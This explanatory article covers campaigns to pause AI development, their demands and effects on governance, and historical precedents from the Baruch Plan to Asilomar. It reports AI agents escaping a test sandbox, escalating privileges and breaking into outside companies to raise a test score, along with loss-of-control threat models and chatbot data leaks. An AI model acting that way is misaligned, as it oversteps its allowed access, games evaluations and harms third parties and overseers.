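# Open letters and campaigns to pause AI development, and their effects on governance

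## What pause campaigns ask for and how they are meant to work

Campaigns to pause AI development ask companies and governments to stop, slow or forbid the building of the most capable AI systems, because they say nobody yet knows how to keep such systems safe. The first to reach a wide public was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Academics and campaigners made most of the calls that followed, but in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed their own petition, and some company heads now favour a slowdown too. The calls differ widely in what they would stop and for how long, so an argument against one often does not apply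 to another.

### How companies build frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is built on a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. These are set roughly at random before training begins. During training, the network is given a stretch of text and predicts the next token, a fragment of a word. An algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the next prediction, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. Developers train the model further on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, until it can follow instructions and act as an agent, carrying out long tasks with a browser or a computer. Developers do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, and they learn much of what a model can do only by testing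 it after training.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with one trillion parameters on ten trillion tokens takes roughly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount above which a rule applies. This model would be above a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but below one of 10²⁶.

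Most proposals for a pause target compute because it stands in for a model's capability, which is harder to measure. When critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the Future of Life Institute answered in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers consider total computation a good proxy for a model's power. Frontier training also needs many thousands of advanced chips from a very narrow supply chain, whereas an algorithm fits on a memory stick. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, counts this need for chips as a significant source of leverage in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. However, better methods draw more capability from the same number of operations, so a fixed compute threshold allows stronger models every year.

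Two more terms recur in nearly every call. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, and the evidence that it is approaching comes largely from AI companies. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May. Anthropic also asked its models for the next step at 129 moments when a human researcher had gone off course. An AI judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time. Where the human's choice had been strong to begin with, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. By September, Anthropic's chief executive had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically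 faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. If that continues, the supply of chips will set the speed of progress, and the number of human scientists will matter less and less.

### The catastrophes at issue

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, name four risks from AI: loss of control over it, misuse by malicious people, war between great powers, and a lasting harmful order such as a global authoritarian regime. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to AI development. The campaigns focus mainly on loss of control and misuse.

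The concern about loss of control starts with training, which reinforces whatever scores well, and that can differ from what the developers wanted. Alignment is the work of closing that gap. In a weak model the gap is a nuisance. A much more capable system with the wrong goal would pursue it more successfully if nobody could correct it or switch it off, and campaigners fear that people would notice too late. A small-scale example came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) reports that the models exploited an unknown flaw in network software, gained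 higher privileges step by step, and reached a machine with internet access. The damage was slight, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet. The incident is good evidence that a model can chase a score in ways its makers never intended, but much weaker evidence about whether a model would hold a lasting goal against human opposition.

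People can misuse an AI model to cause harm even if the model has no harmful goals of its own. The Future of Life Institute cites a 2022 experiment in which a model for designing medicines designed new biochemical weapons instead. Cyberattacks are the more immediate risk. Within weeks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in widely used software as part of a programme to repair them, and an attacker could use the same ability. A pause in training would delay stronger models of this kind but would do nothing about those already released, especially open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

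Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to destroy civilisation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) quotes Nate Soares of MIRI describing a dispute between people who put the chance at 2–20% and people who put it at 90% or more. Others think the scenario is speculative. The case for slowing down requires only that the danger is real and that safety research takes time, but how long a delay it justifies depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe.

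### Six demands

The 2023 letter called for a voluntary pause of fixed length, with a government moratorium as the fallback. Other proposals make a pause depend on test results. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that frontier developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and halt work when they find any. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that labs should pause if they find such capabilities. Pacing, the term Amodei prefers, means limiting how fast capabilities grow while training continues, so that companies have time to make each model safe and outside evaluators have time to confirm that it is. The staff petition of July 2026 asked only that the US government support work on tools for slowing AI development, in case a slowdown is needed.

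At the stricter end, Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop AI development everywhere, and later use it for a Halt that might last decades. The statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (2025) would prohibit only the development of superintelligence.

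| Demand | Who must act | What stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary six-month pause | All laboratories able to train beyond GPT-4; governments if they do not | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4; other research and existing products continue | The calendar, after at least six months spent writing shared safety rules |
| Conditional pause | Any developer whose model fails a safety test, and rivals that have agreed to join | Work on the dangerous capability | Safeguards good enough to pass the test |
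| Pacing | Frontier companies first, then democratic governments, then rival states | Nothing outright; capabilities grow more slowly | No fixed end; each advance waits for safety work and outside checks |
| Building the ability to pause later | The US government, with other states and the companies | Nothing for now | Left open until somebody uses the tools |
| Indefinite moratorium | Governments worldwide, by agreement | Development and deployment of frontier models | Justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophic risk |
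| Outright ban | Governments | Development of superintelligence; other AI continues | In the 2025 statement, broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support; the strictest versions name no end |

The last two rows are more similar than their names suggest. The 2025 statement uses the word "prohibition" but sets two very demanding conditions for lifting it, which makes it a moratorium. Some of the other rows are competing proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asks for legal speed limits on AI development and calls a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable.

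Anthropic argues that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides whether those conditions have been met. The public appeals cover the first two points reasonably well but the third badly, which matters because whoever makes those decisions would hold a great deal of power. The 2023 letter mentions independent outside experts but not who would appoint them, and the 2025 statement does not specify who would certify a scientific consensus.

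### From signature to policy

An open letter binds nobody. Organisers expect it to work through a chain of effects, and the chain can break at any link.

Pause campaigns first try to show that experts agree. A researcher who privately fears the technology cannot tell how many colleagues feel the same, and a public list of names informs all of them at once. The preamble to the 2025 statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), says the aim is to create "common knowledge" of expert opposition. But people choose whether to sign, so a list proves only that some experts are worried. Mowshowitz relays one count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed the July 2026 petition. A signature also doesn't always mean agreement. The Decoder reports that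 Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he believed deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. Repeated surveys that ask randomly chosen researchers the same questions would be far better evidence of what experts think.

Well-known signatories should then make the worry respectable, so that others risk less by voicing it. The evidence for this would be people with careers or shares at stake who had kept quiet before and who say the letter led them to speak up. Axios describes a campaign that moved from academics and AI sceptics to company co-founders and chief scientists. That is consistent with this effect, but OpenAI had disclosed the break-ins a week before the petition, which alone could explain much of the shift.

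Press coverage is easy to count but hard to attribute to a letter, because a new model draws headlines with or without one. The useful measure is the share of articles that cite the letter each week, compared with the trend before it. Measuring a change in public opinion requires polls with identical wording before and after the letter. The organisers of the 2025 statement reported that 64% agreed with it and 5% supported the status quo, but a single poll cannot show that anybody changed their mind.

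Pause campaigns also try to influence politicians. A legislator can more easily defend regulating a rich industry when the industry's own engineers ask for rules. About a week after the staff petition, the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) endorsed it and called for mandatory rules, also citing the recent break-ins. The endorsement fits this pattern, but a press statement is easy to issue. A bill that takes up the letter's request, a changed vote, or an official's account of having acted because of the letter would be stronger evidence of its influence.

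Finally, a pause is meant to work through its effect on rivals. Axios calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks this may be too gloomy and offers an example with two countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence alone, 60% if its competitor gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. The country does better to rush if its competitor is rushing, but if the competitor holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk.

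Whether winning is worth that risk depends on how bad a world led by the competitor would be. Let extinction have a value of 0, a world led by one's own side 1, a world led by the competitor *v*, and a shared world the midpoint, (1 + *v*)/2. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2. Restraint is better whenever *v* is above roughly 0.11, which is true for anyone who doesn't think a competitor's victory would be almost as bad as extinction. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to do what it expects the other to do. An open letter can matter by changing those expectations. As Carlsmith concedes, it will not persuade a government or company that thinks the danger is imaginary.

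Some companies have already made conditional promises. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. OpenAI promises in *AI policy window* to promote international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. A company would confirm such promises by delaying a training run because a rival had delayed one, with some way for each to check that the other was keeping to the limit.

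### Three forms of centralised control

The main objection to these proposals is that they could concentrate decisions about AI in a few hands. Such centralised control can take three forms, which call for different safeguards.

A world authority would be an international body with the power to permit or forbid AI development everywhere. A worldwide pause might produce one because somebody would have to inspect data centres in every country and punish cheating, even by the strongest states. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* calls for an international organisation that would make a coordinated slowdown possible, though a body that only coordinates would have far less power than a world authority.

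If a few governments controlled AI, the states with the chips and the leading companies would make the decisions. A pause might lead to this if the United States and China agreed on limits between themselves and imposed them on everyone else. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the staff petition, thinks those two countries would be enough to begin with.

Control by a few companies would mean that the leading developers set the limits, formally or by private understanding. A pause might lead to this if those firms wrote the rules and the rules kept newcomers out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises this objection to Amodei, whose company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it.

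Carlsmith attributes the pressure to centralise power mainly to collective restraint, since a company that slows down alone needs nobody to police the others. Power can also concentrate without a pause. Barnett and Scher describe a "US National Project" in which the US government races ahead and takes control of AI development worldwide. They rate the risk of a harmful lock-in as high for this project, and as middling for both the Halt they favour and light regulation of private companies.

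## Earlier calls by scientists to halt a technology, 1945 to 2019

The 2023 letter cited human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics as proof that society can pause dangerous technologies. It left out the atomic bomb, although alarm about the bomb led the US government to propose a world authority over atomic energy.

### The atomic scientists and the Baruch Plan

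In June 1945, a month before the first test of an atomic bomb, scientists on the US bomb project in Chicago sent the Secretary of War a warning now called the Franck Report. They argued that secrecy could not preserve the American lead, because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics. They also argued that buying up uranium would not work, because a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some. They estimated that rivals might need three or four years to catch up. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

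The committee suggested demonstrating the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island, then offering to renounce it if other nations accepted effective control. An international board could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough for a bomb, though that would also rule out nuclear power. The board could instead track every pound of ore mined.

In July 1945, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States*, which asked him not to use the atomic bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused publicly stated terms of surrender. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Szilard Petition*, neither the President nor the Secretary of War saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Officials later sorted the signers into lists of "Important" and "Not Important", and Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, infers that officials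 used the lists to retaliate. Unlike the AI company staff of July 2026, these scientists worked in wartime secrecy and could not appeal to the press or to voters.

The scientists' ideas gained influence after the war. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), US Secretary of State James Byrnes came to support international control after finding that the bomb gave him no advantage in bargaining with Moscow. He appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. It relied on a panel led by David Lilienthal, a public administrator, and guided by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

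*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, completed in March 1946, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that could produce bomb material. It would also study atomic explosives so that it would be the first to learn of new dangers. Countries could run small research reactors, and later power plants, under licence. The panel saw the risk in giving one body so much power and warned against "unnecessary concentration of functions in the Authority".

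The Authority's monopoly on uranium mining was supposed to make cheating easy to spot, because any mine it didn't run would be a violation. Inspectors wouldn't have to work out whether a country's mine was for peaceful purposes. A limit on AI training lacks this advantage, because the chips that train a forbidden model can also run a permitted one. Only a ban on large data centres would make violations as obvious.

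President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to lead the negotiations. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the Authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when an adequate system of control was working. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries disarm first, destroying their bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, and that the veto stay.

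In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The United States and the Soviet Union had both kept working on the bomb during the talks. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the number of bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

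Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan faced so many obstacles that removing one or two would not have saved it. The two sides could not find a sequence of steps that left neither exposed. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources at the outset, while the United States kept its bombs and could still walk away. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, information about their research and about their uranium reserves, and that Washington wanted both before committing itself. Inspection was an even harder problem, because any scheme thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have opened up the Soviet Union more than Stalin considered safe.

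The Soviet Union also had reason to doubt that the Authority would be neutral. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* points out that most members of the UN General Assembly leaned towards the United States. The veto protected the Soviet Union against them. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, denounced Baruch's plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly.

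Neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted a deal very much. In August 1945, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. American officials wanted the bomb to deter the Soviet army in Europe, and many of them expected to stay ahead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union had only poor-quality uranium and lacked the skill to extract it quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have changed the result.

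Writers on AI draw different lessons from this failure. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial measures, such as those of the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty and calls for AI agreements that make it easier for them to do so. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses later treaty bodies for nuclear and chemical weapons as models for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) relays a warning that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. The warning applies to any limit on AI that the United States proposes while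 its companies are ahead.

All these lessons come from a single episode, and AI differs from the bomb in ways that mostly make control harder. Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies build AI and much of the world economy already uses it. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. But they also think that today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and that their interests are less directly opposed.

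### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

The next halt concerned recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together from different sources, and biologists arranged it largely among themselves. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who was teaching a course she was attending, telephoned Berg's laboratory in alarm, and Mertz dropped the experiment (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had given *E. coli* new genes for antibiotic resistance. Worried colleagues asked the US National Academy of Sciences to act.

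In July 1974, Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, responded with *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the journal *Science*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only that scientists think carefully about other work with animal DNA. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of such research, to oversee safety tests and draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

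Many scientists protested, but every laboratory observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, and most agreed to resume work under strict rules. In July 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that matched each type of experiment to a level of containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers on exit. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Within a few years researchers concluded that the dangers were minimal.

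Congress passed no law, so scientists continued to regulate themselves with guidance from an NIH committee. The NIH could withhold funding from anyone who broke the rules. Frontier AI has no equivalent funder, so self-regulation would mean control by a few companies.

Critics have long objected to how the biologists kept control. In Yi's summary, they argue that the participants treated the issue as a technical one for specialists, excluded others whom the technology might affect, and set aside its ethical and social consequences. Those questions were already public, and *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* quotes a 1973 medical magazine that described human genetic engineering as widely discussed by laypeople and scientists. One participant later regretted that the conference had done almost nothing about the effect of big business on universities and society.

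The narrow agenda probably helps explain why the halt ended so smoothly. Laboratories could measure whether a weakened bacterium survived, but no experiment could have settled who should control genetic engineering. The agenda also left commercial interests largely unexamined. In November 1974, four months into the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique Cohen and Boyer had developed. Boyer's commercial plans led to the founding of the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. A laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, later broke the new safety rules during the race to clone the insulin gene.

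### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s relied on mass support. Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, wrote its founding appeal in 1980. She asked the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Each country could check much of the other's compliance with satellites and other equipment it already had, so the proposal needed no world authority. Both would have kept their existing arsenals.

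Up to a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for a nuclear freeze the following May. President Reagan's administration argued that a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages, and the Senate rejected it. Production and deployment continued, but in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives public pressure much of the credit for the turn to arms control, while others give more credit to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

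The nuclear freeze campaign is the closest precedent for a campaign that wants the United States and China to stop AI development together. It had a simple demand and drew far more people to street protests than any AI campaign has, but it did not win a freeze. Verifying a nuclear freeze would also have been easier than verifying an AI pause, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot show what a data centre is computing.

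### Dangerous viruses and edited embryos

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new abilities. The disputed experiments make a virus deadlier or easier to spread. After two teams made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets, leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012 and extended it to about a year. In 2014, after safety lapses at US government laboratories, another group of scientists called for a halt to creating potential pandemic viruses until the risks had been properly assessed.

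In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The US government controlled only the work it paid for, so it asked researchers with other funding to join voluntarily. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the US health department adopted a special review for such proposals. Scientists argued throughout about which experiments the pause covered, much as critics later asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant.

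The 2019 call concerned heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that children can pass the change on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. The following March Berg, who had led the 1974 letter, joined 17 other scientists and ethicists from seven countries in calling for a global moratorium. For a fixed period, perhaps five years, no country would allow anyone to create gene-edited children, though laboratory research could continue. After that each government could decide for itself whether to allow it, provided it gave public notice, consulted other countries and had broad support at home.

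Governments never jointly adopted the moratorium on heritable genome editing, and control stayed with each country. Many countries already prohibited the practice, and in July 2019 the World Health Organization urged regulators everywhere not to allow it. A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison that December. *Trust in Science* had already noted that the debate over CRISPR–Cas9, the editing tool He used, was following the path of 1974: informal talks, a published call for restraint, then a larger conference. That process had not stopped He. His violation affected a few children, but campaigners fear that a single AI developer who ignored a halt could endanger everyone.

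### Size, visibility and money

| Case | Who could do the work | How others could detect it | Commercial pressure | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945–46 | One government, with others close behind | Mines, large plants, later tests | Low; military pressure very high | Nothing |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small circle of specialist laboratories | Publications and grant applications | Growing quickly | Two kinds of experiment, for about seven months |
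| Nuclear freeze, 1980s | Two governments held most of the weapons | Satellites and seismometers | Some, from arms makers; military pressure high | Nothing |
| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | A few specialist laboratories | Grant applications | Very low | Federal funding, for about three years |
| Genome editing, 2019 | Many fertility and genetics laboratories | Usually only after a birth | Low | No joint moratorium; many national bans |

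The halts that held covered narrow kinds of experiment in small fields. Berg recalls in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* that about eighty people discussed the hazards of genetic engineering with him at a summer school in Sicily in 1971. The Future of Life Institute likewise said that its 2023 request addressed "a very small pool of actors". In 1946, an agreement between just two governments could have halted the atomic bomb, but each thought its security depended on the weapon. AI has few leading developers, but governments also want the technology.

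The biologists' 1974 moratorium needed almost no inspectors, because a scientist who broke it could gain little credit without publishing the result. An AI company can train a model in private and profit from it without disclosing its methods. The inventors of gene splicing also lost very little by the moratorium, since Stanford could file its patent application while the experiments were paused. A frontier AI company that stopped training for seven months would risk losing customers to rivals that continued.

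## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute tried to remove the commercial risk of pausing alone by asking every leading laboratory to stop at the same time. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, while companies were rushing to add chatbots to search engines and office software. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and the heads of several nonprofits. The letter is dated 22 March. About a week later, someone broke the embargo on social media, and the letter became public earlier than the institute had intended.

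### What the institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute's letter cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point leading developers might need to get independent review before training new systems, and to agree on limits to the growth of training compute. "We agree," the letter added. "That point is now." It called for a pause that covered all the key developers and that outsiders could verify. If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

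The letter proposed that the laboratories and outside experts spend the six months writing shared safety rules. Any system that followed the rules would have to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. No laboratory had a test that could establish this in 2023, so a pause that waited for such proof would have lasted far longer than six months. The Future of Life Institute moved towards an open-ended pause within weeks. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a paper for governments that the institute published on 12 April, described the request as a pause until the laboratories had such rules in place.

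The paper made seven recommendations that governments could follow whether or not the laboratories paused. Outside auditors would have to certify powerful general-purpose models before release. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment before using large amounts of computing power, and sellers of chips and cloud services would have to check who their customers were. Software built into the chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. Each country would set up an AI agency with enforcement powers. Developers of general-purpose models would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had not been negligent.

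The institute also wanted developers to embed hidden marks in their models to help trace anyone who leaked them, because somebody had just leaked LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared only with approved researchers. It wanted more public money for safety research, because only about 100 people worldwide worked on it full time, while private investors had put nearly $100 billion into AI in 2022. Finally, it asked for standards that would help people recognise AI-generated content.

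These measures would have given most of the new power to national governments. The institute wanted the agencies to coordinate eventually through an international body, but it did not propose a world authority with power to forbid training. It saw the danger of centralised control as coming from companies, and warned of "enormous power in the hands of a small number of unelected corporations". It proposed no safeguards against a government that misused its new agency. It conceded that governments might not finish this work in six months, but thought a pause would "hold the moving target still" while they began.

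### Who signed, and why

The letter had more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March (Kahn, 2023) and 27,565 by 5 May, according to the Future of Life Institute. The best known were Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. John Hopfield and Daron Acemoglu, who both won Nobel prizes the following year, also signed, as did Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A few researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, signed, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

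The early list also contained forged signatures. Pranksters had added China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, one of the letter's main opponents, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute then began verifying each new name.

Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories what they had meant by signing (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). They emailed 143 people, including the first hundred with public addresses and nearly everyone from MIT who had signed early. Of the 37 who responded, 21 were interviewed at length and the others filled in a form. The interviewees lived on five continents and ranged from retired academics to company heads, and each approved the students' account of their views.

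Almost none of them had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the institute had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

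Some signatories wanted to influence companies, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped to reach regulators, because he did not think a thousand signatures would change anything by themselves. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave reliably in unfamiliar situations, would have been content with publicity for the risks even if the moratorium failed.

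Most respondents did not share the institute's fear of catastrophe. James Koppel, a software researcher who did, argued that even a 1% chance of extinction was reason enough not to build more powerful systems. Far more worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the badly paid workers who filter toxic material. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, complained that a civil engineer with a new kind of bridge would never just build it and let the public try it. Reiner thought that a few companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest states. The signatories shared a belief that AI was moving too fast and that the market alone could not be left to govern it.

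Struckman and Kupiec wrote their study for a university course, and only a quarter of the people they approached replied. They usually write "several" or "many" instead of giving a count. Their respondents were early signatories, many of whom the institute had approached personally, so the thousands who signed later may have had different reasons. But even this small sample shows that the number of signatures is not a count of experts who feared extinction.

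### Exaggerated powers and present harms

The institute's letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, in its first footnote. Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote the paper, rejected the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds encourages people to trust chatbots too much and to blame the machine for what its makers do. They blamed longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the distant future, for drawing attention away from people whom AI was already hurting. They said companies were exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted a law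 requiring developers to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and a say for the people most affected, such as migrants, artists and gig workers.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a related case in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil. For each danger in the letter, they named a less dramatic one that already existed. The institute feared floods of propaganda, but Kapoor and Narayanan thought propagandists found it much harder to distribute falsehoods than to write them. They worried more about careless use of AI. The news site CNET, for example, had published 77 financial articles drafted with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 of them. They expected AI to shift power from workers to companies well before it made all jobs obsolete. Users had also already tricked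 nearly every chatbot into leaking confidential details, and the two expected this problem to get worse once people connected chatbots to their email and other accounts.

Kapoor and Narayanan also thought the letter would help the companies it was supposed to restrain, because warnings about almost magical powers are good advertising and fear of misuse gives a company an excuse to keep its models secret. This was an early form of the objection that a pause would lead to control by a few companies. They added that containment suits nuclear weapons much better than language models, which cost far less to build. A compressed version of LLaMA, in the same class as OpenAI's earlier GPT-3, already ran on a 2020 MacBook. They preferred regulating each use of AI under product safety and consumer protection laws.

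The Future of Life Institute replied that people could work on present and future harms at the same time, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and a US standard on managing AI risk. It accepted that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match human abilities, but argued that society should prepare anyway because the consequences would be so large if it was right.

The two camps disagreed less about policy than their language suggests. Liability, outside audits and labels on synthetic media would all help with present harms, and many of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had the same worries as Gebru and her colleagues. The main disagreement was over the pause itself. The critics were right that it would have done nothing about models already in use, though the institute never claimed it would. They were also right that containment fails once a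 model can run on a laptop, but the MacBook example did not count against the institute's request, which was to stop only the largest training runs, and those needed thousands of specialised chips for months.

The charge of exaggeration has become much harder to defend. Kapoor and Narayanan dismissed concern about human-level AI as "fever dreams", but just over three years later Anthropic's models were writing most of the company's code and finding thousands of serious flaws in other people's software. A critic could fairly say in March 2023 that the institute had overrated GPT-4, but it was much riskier to assume that later models would not match the institute's description.

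### Unworkable, or harmful if it worked

On 7 April LeCun and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, held an online discussion called *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). LeCun accepted government regulation of products but saw no reason to regulate research, which could make the technology safer. He thought it was too early to design safeguards for human-level AI, just as nobody could have designed seat belts before cars existed.

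Ng's *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* summarises their case. Ng argued that competing companies would not stop voluntarily, so only governments could make a pause work, and that government intervention would damage competition and innovation even more. He also argued that a pause would delay valuable products and achieve little, because six months hardly matters in a process that he expected to take decades.

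The last two points are in tension. If six months is trivial compared with the decades ahead, losing six months of progress is a small sacrifice too. Ng could answer that the benefits were already arriving while the dangers were far away, so a pause in 2023 would have delayed the benefits without making anyone safer. That answer is consistent, but it relies entirely on his forecast. It is much weaker if AI is already speeding up the development of its successors, as Amodei reported in 2026.

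Ng also rejected the comparison with Asilomar. He said a modified virus could plausibly escape from a laboratory and infect people, but he saw no realistic risk that an AI system would escape. He was thinking of a system clever enough to defeat everyone who tried to stop it, and no system has done that. But the comparison looks more reasonable than it did in 2023, because OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026.

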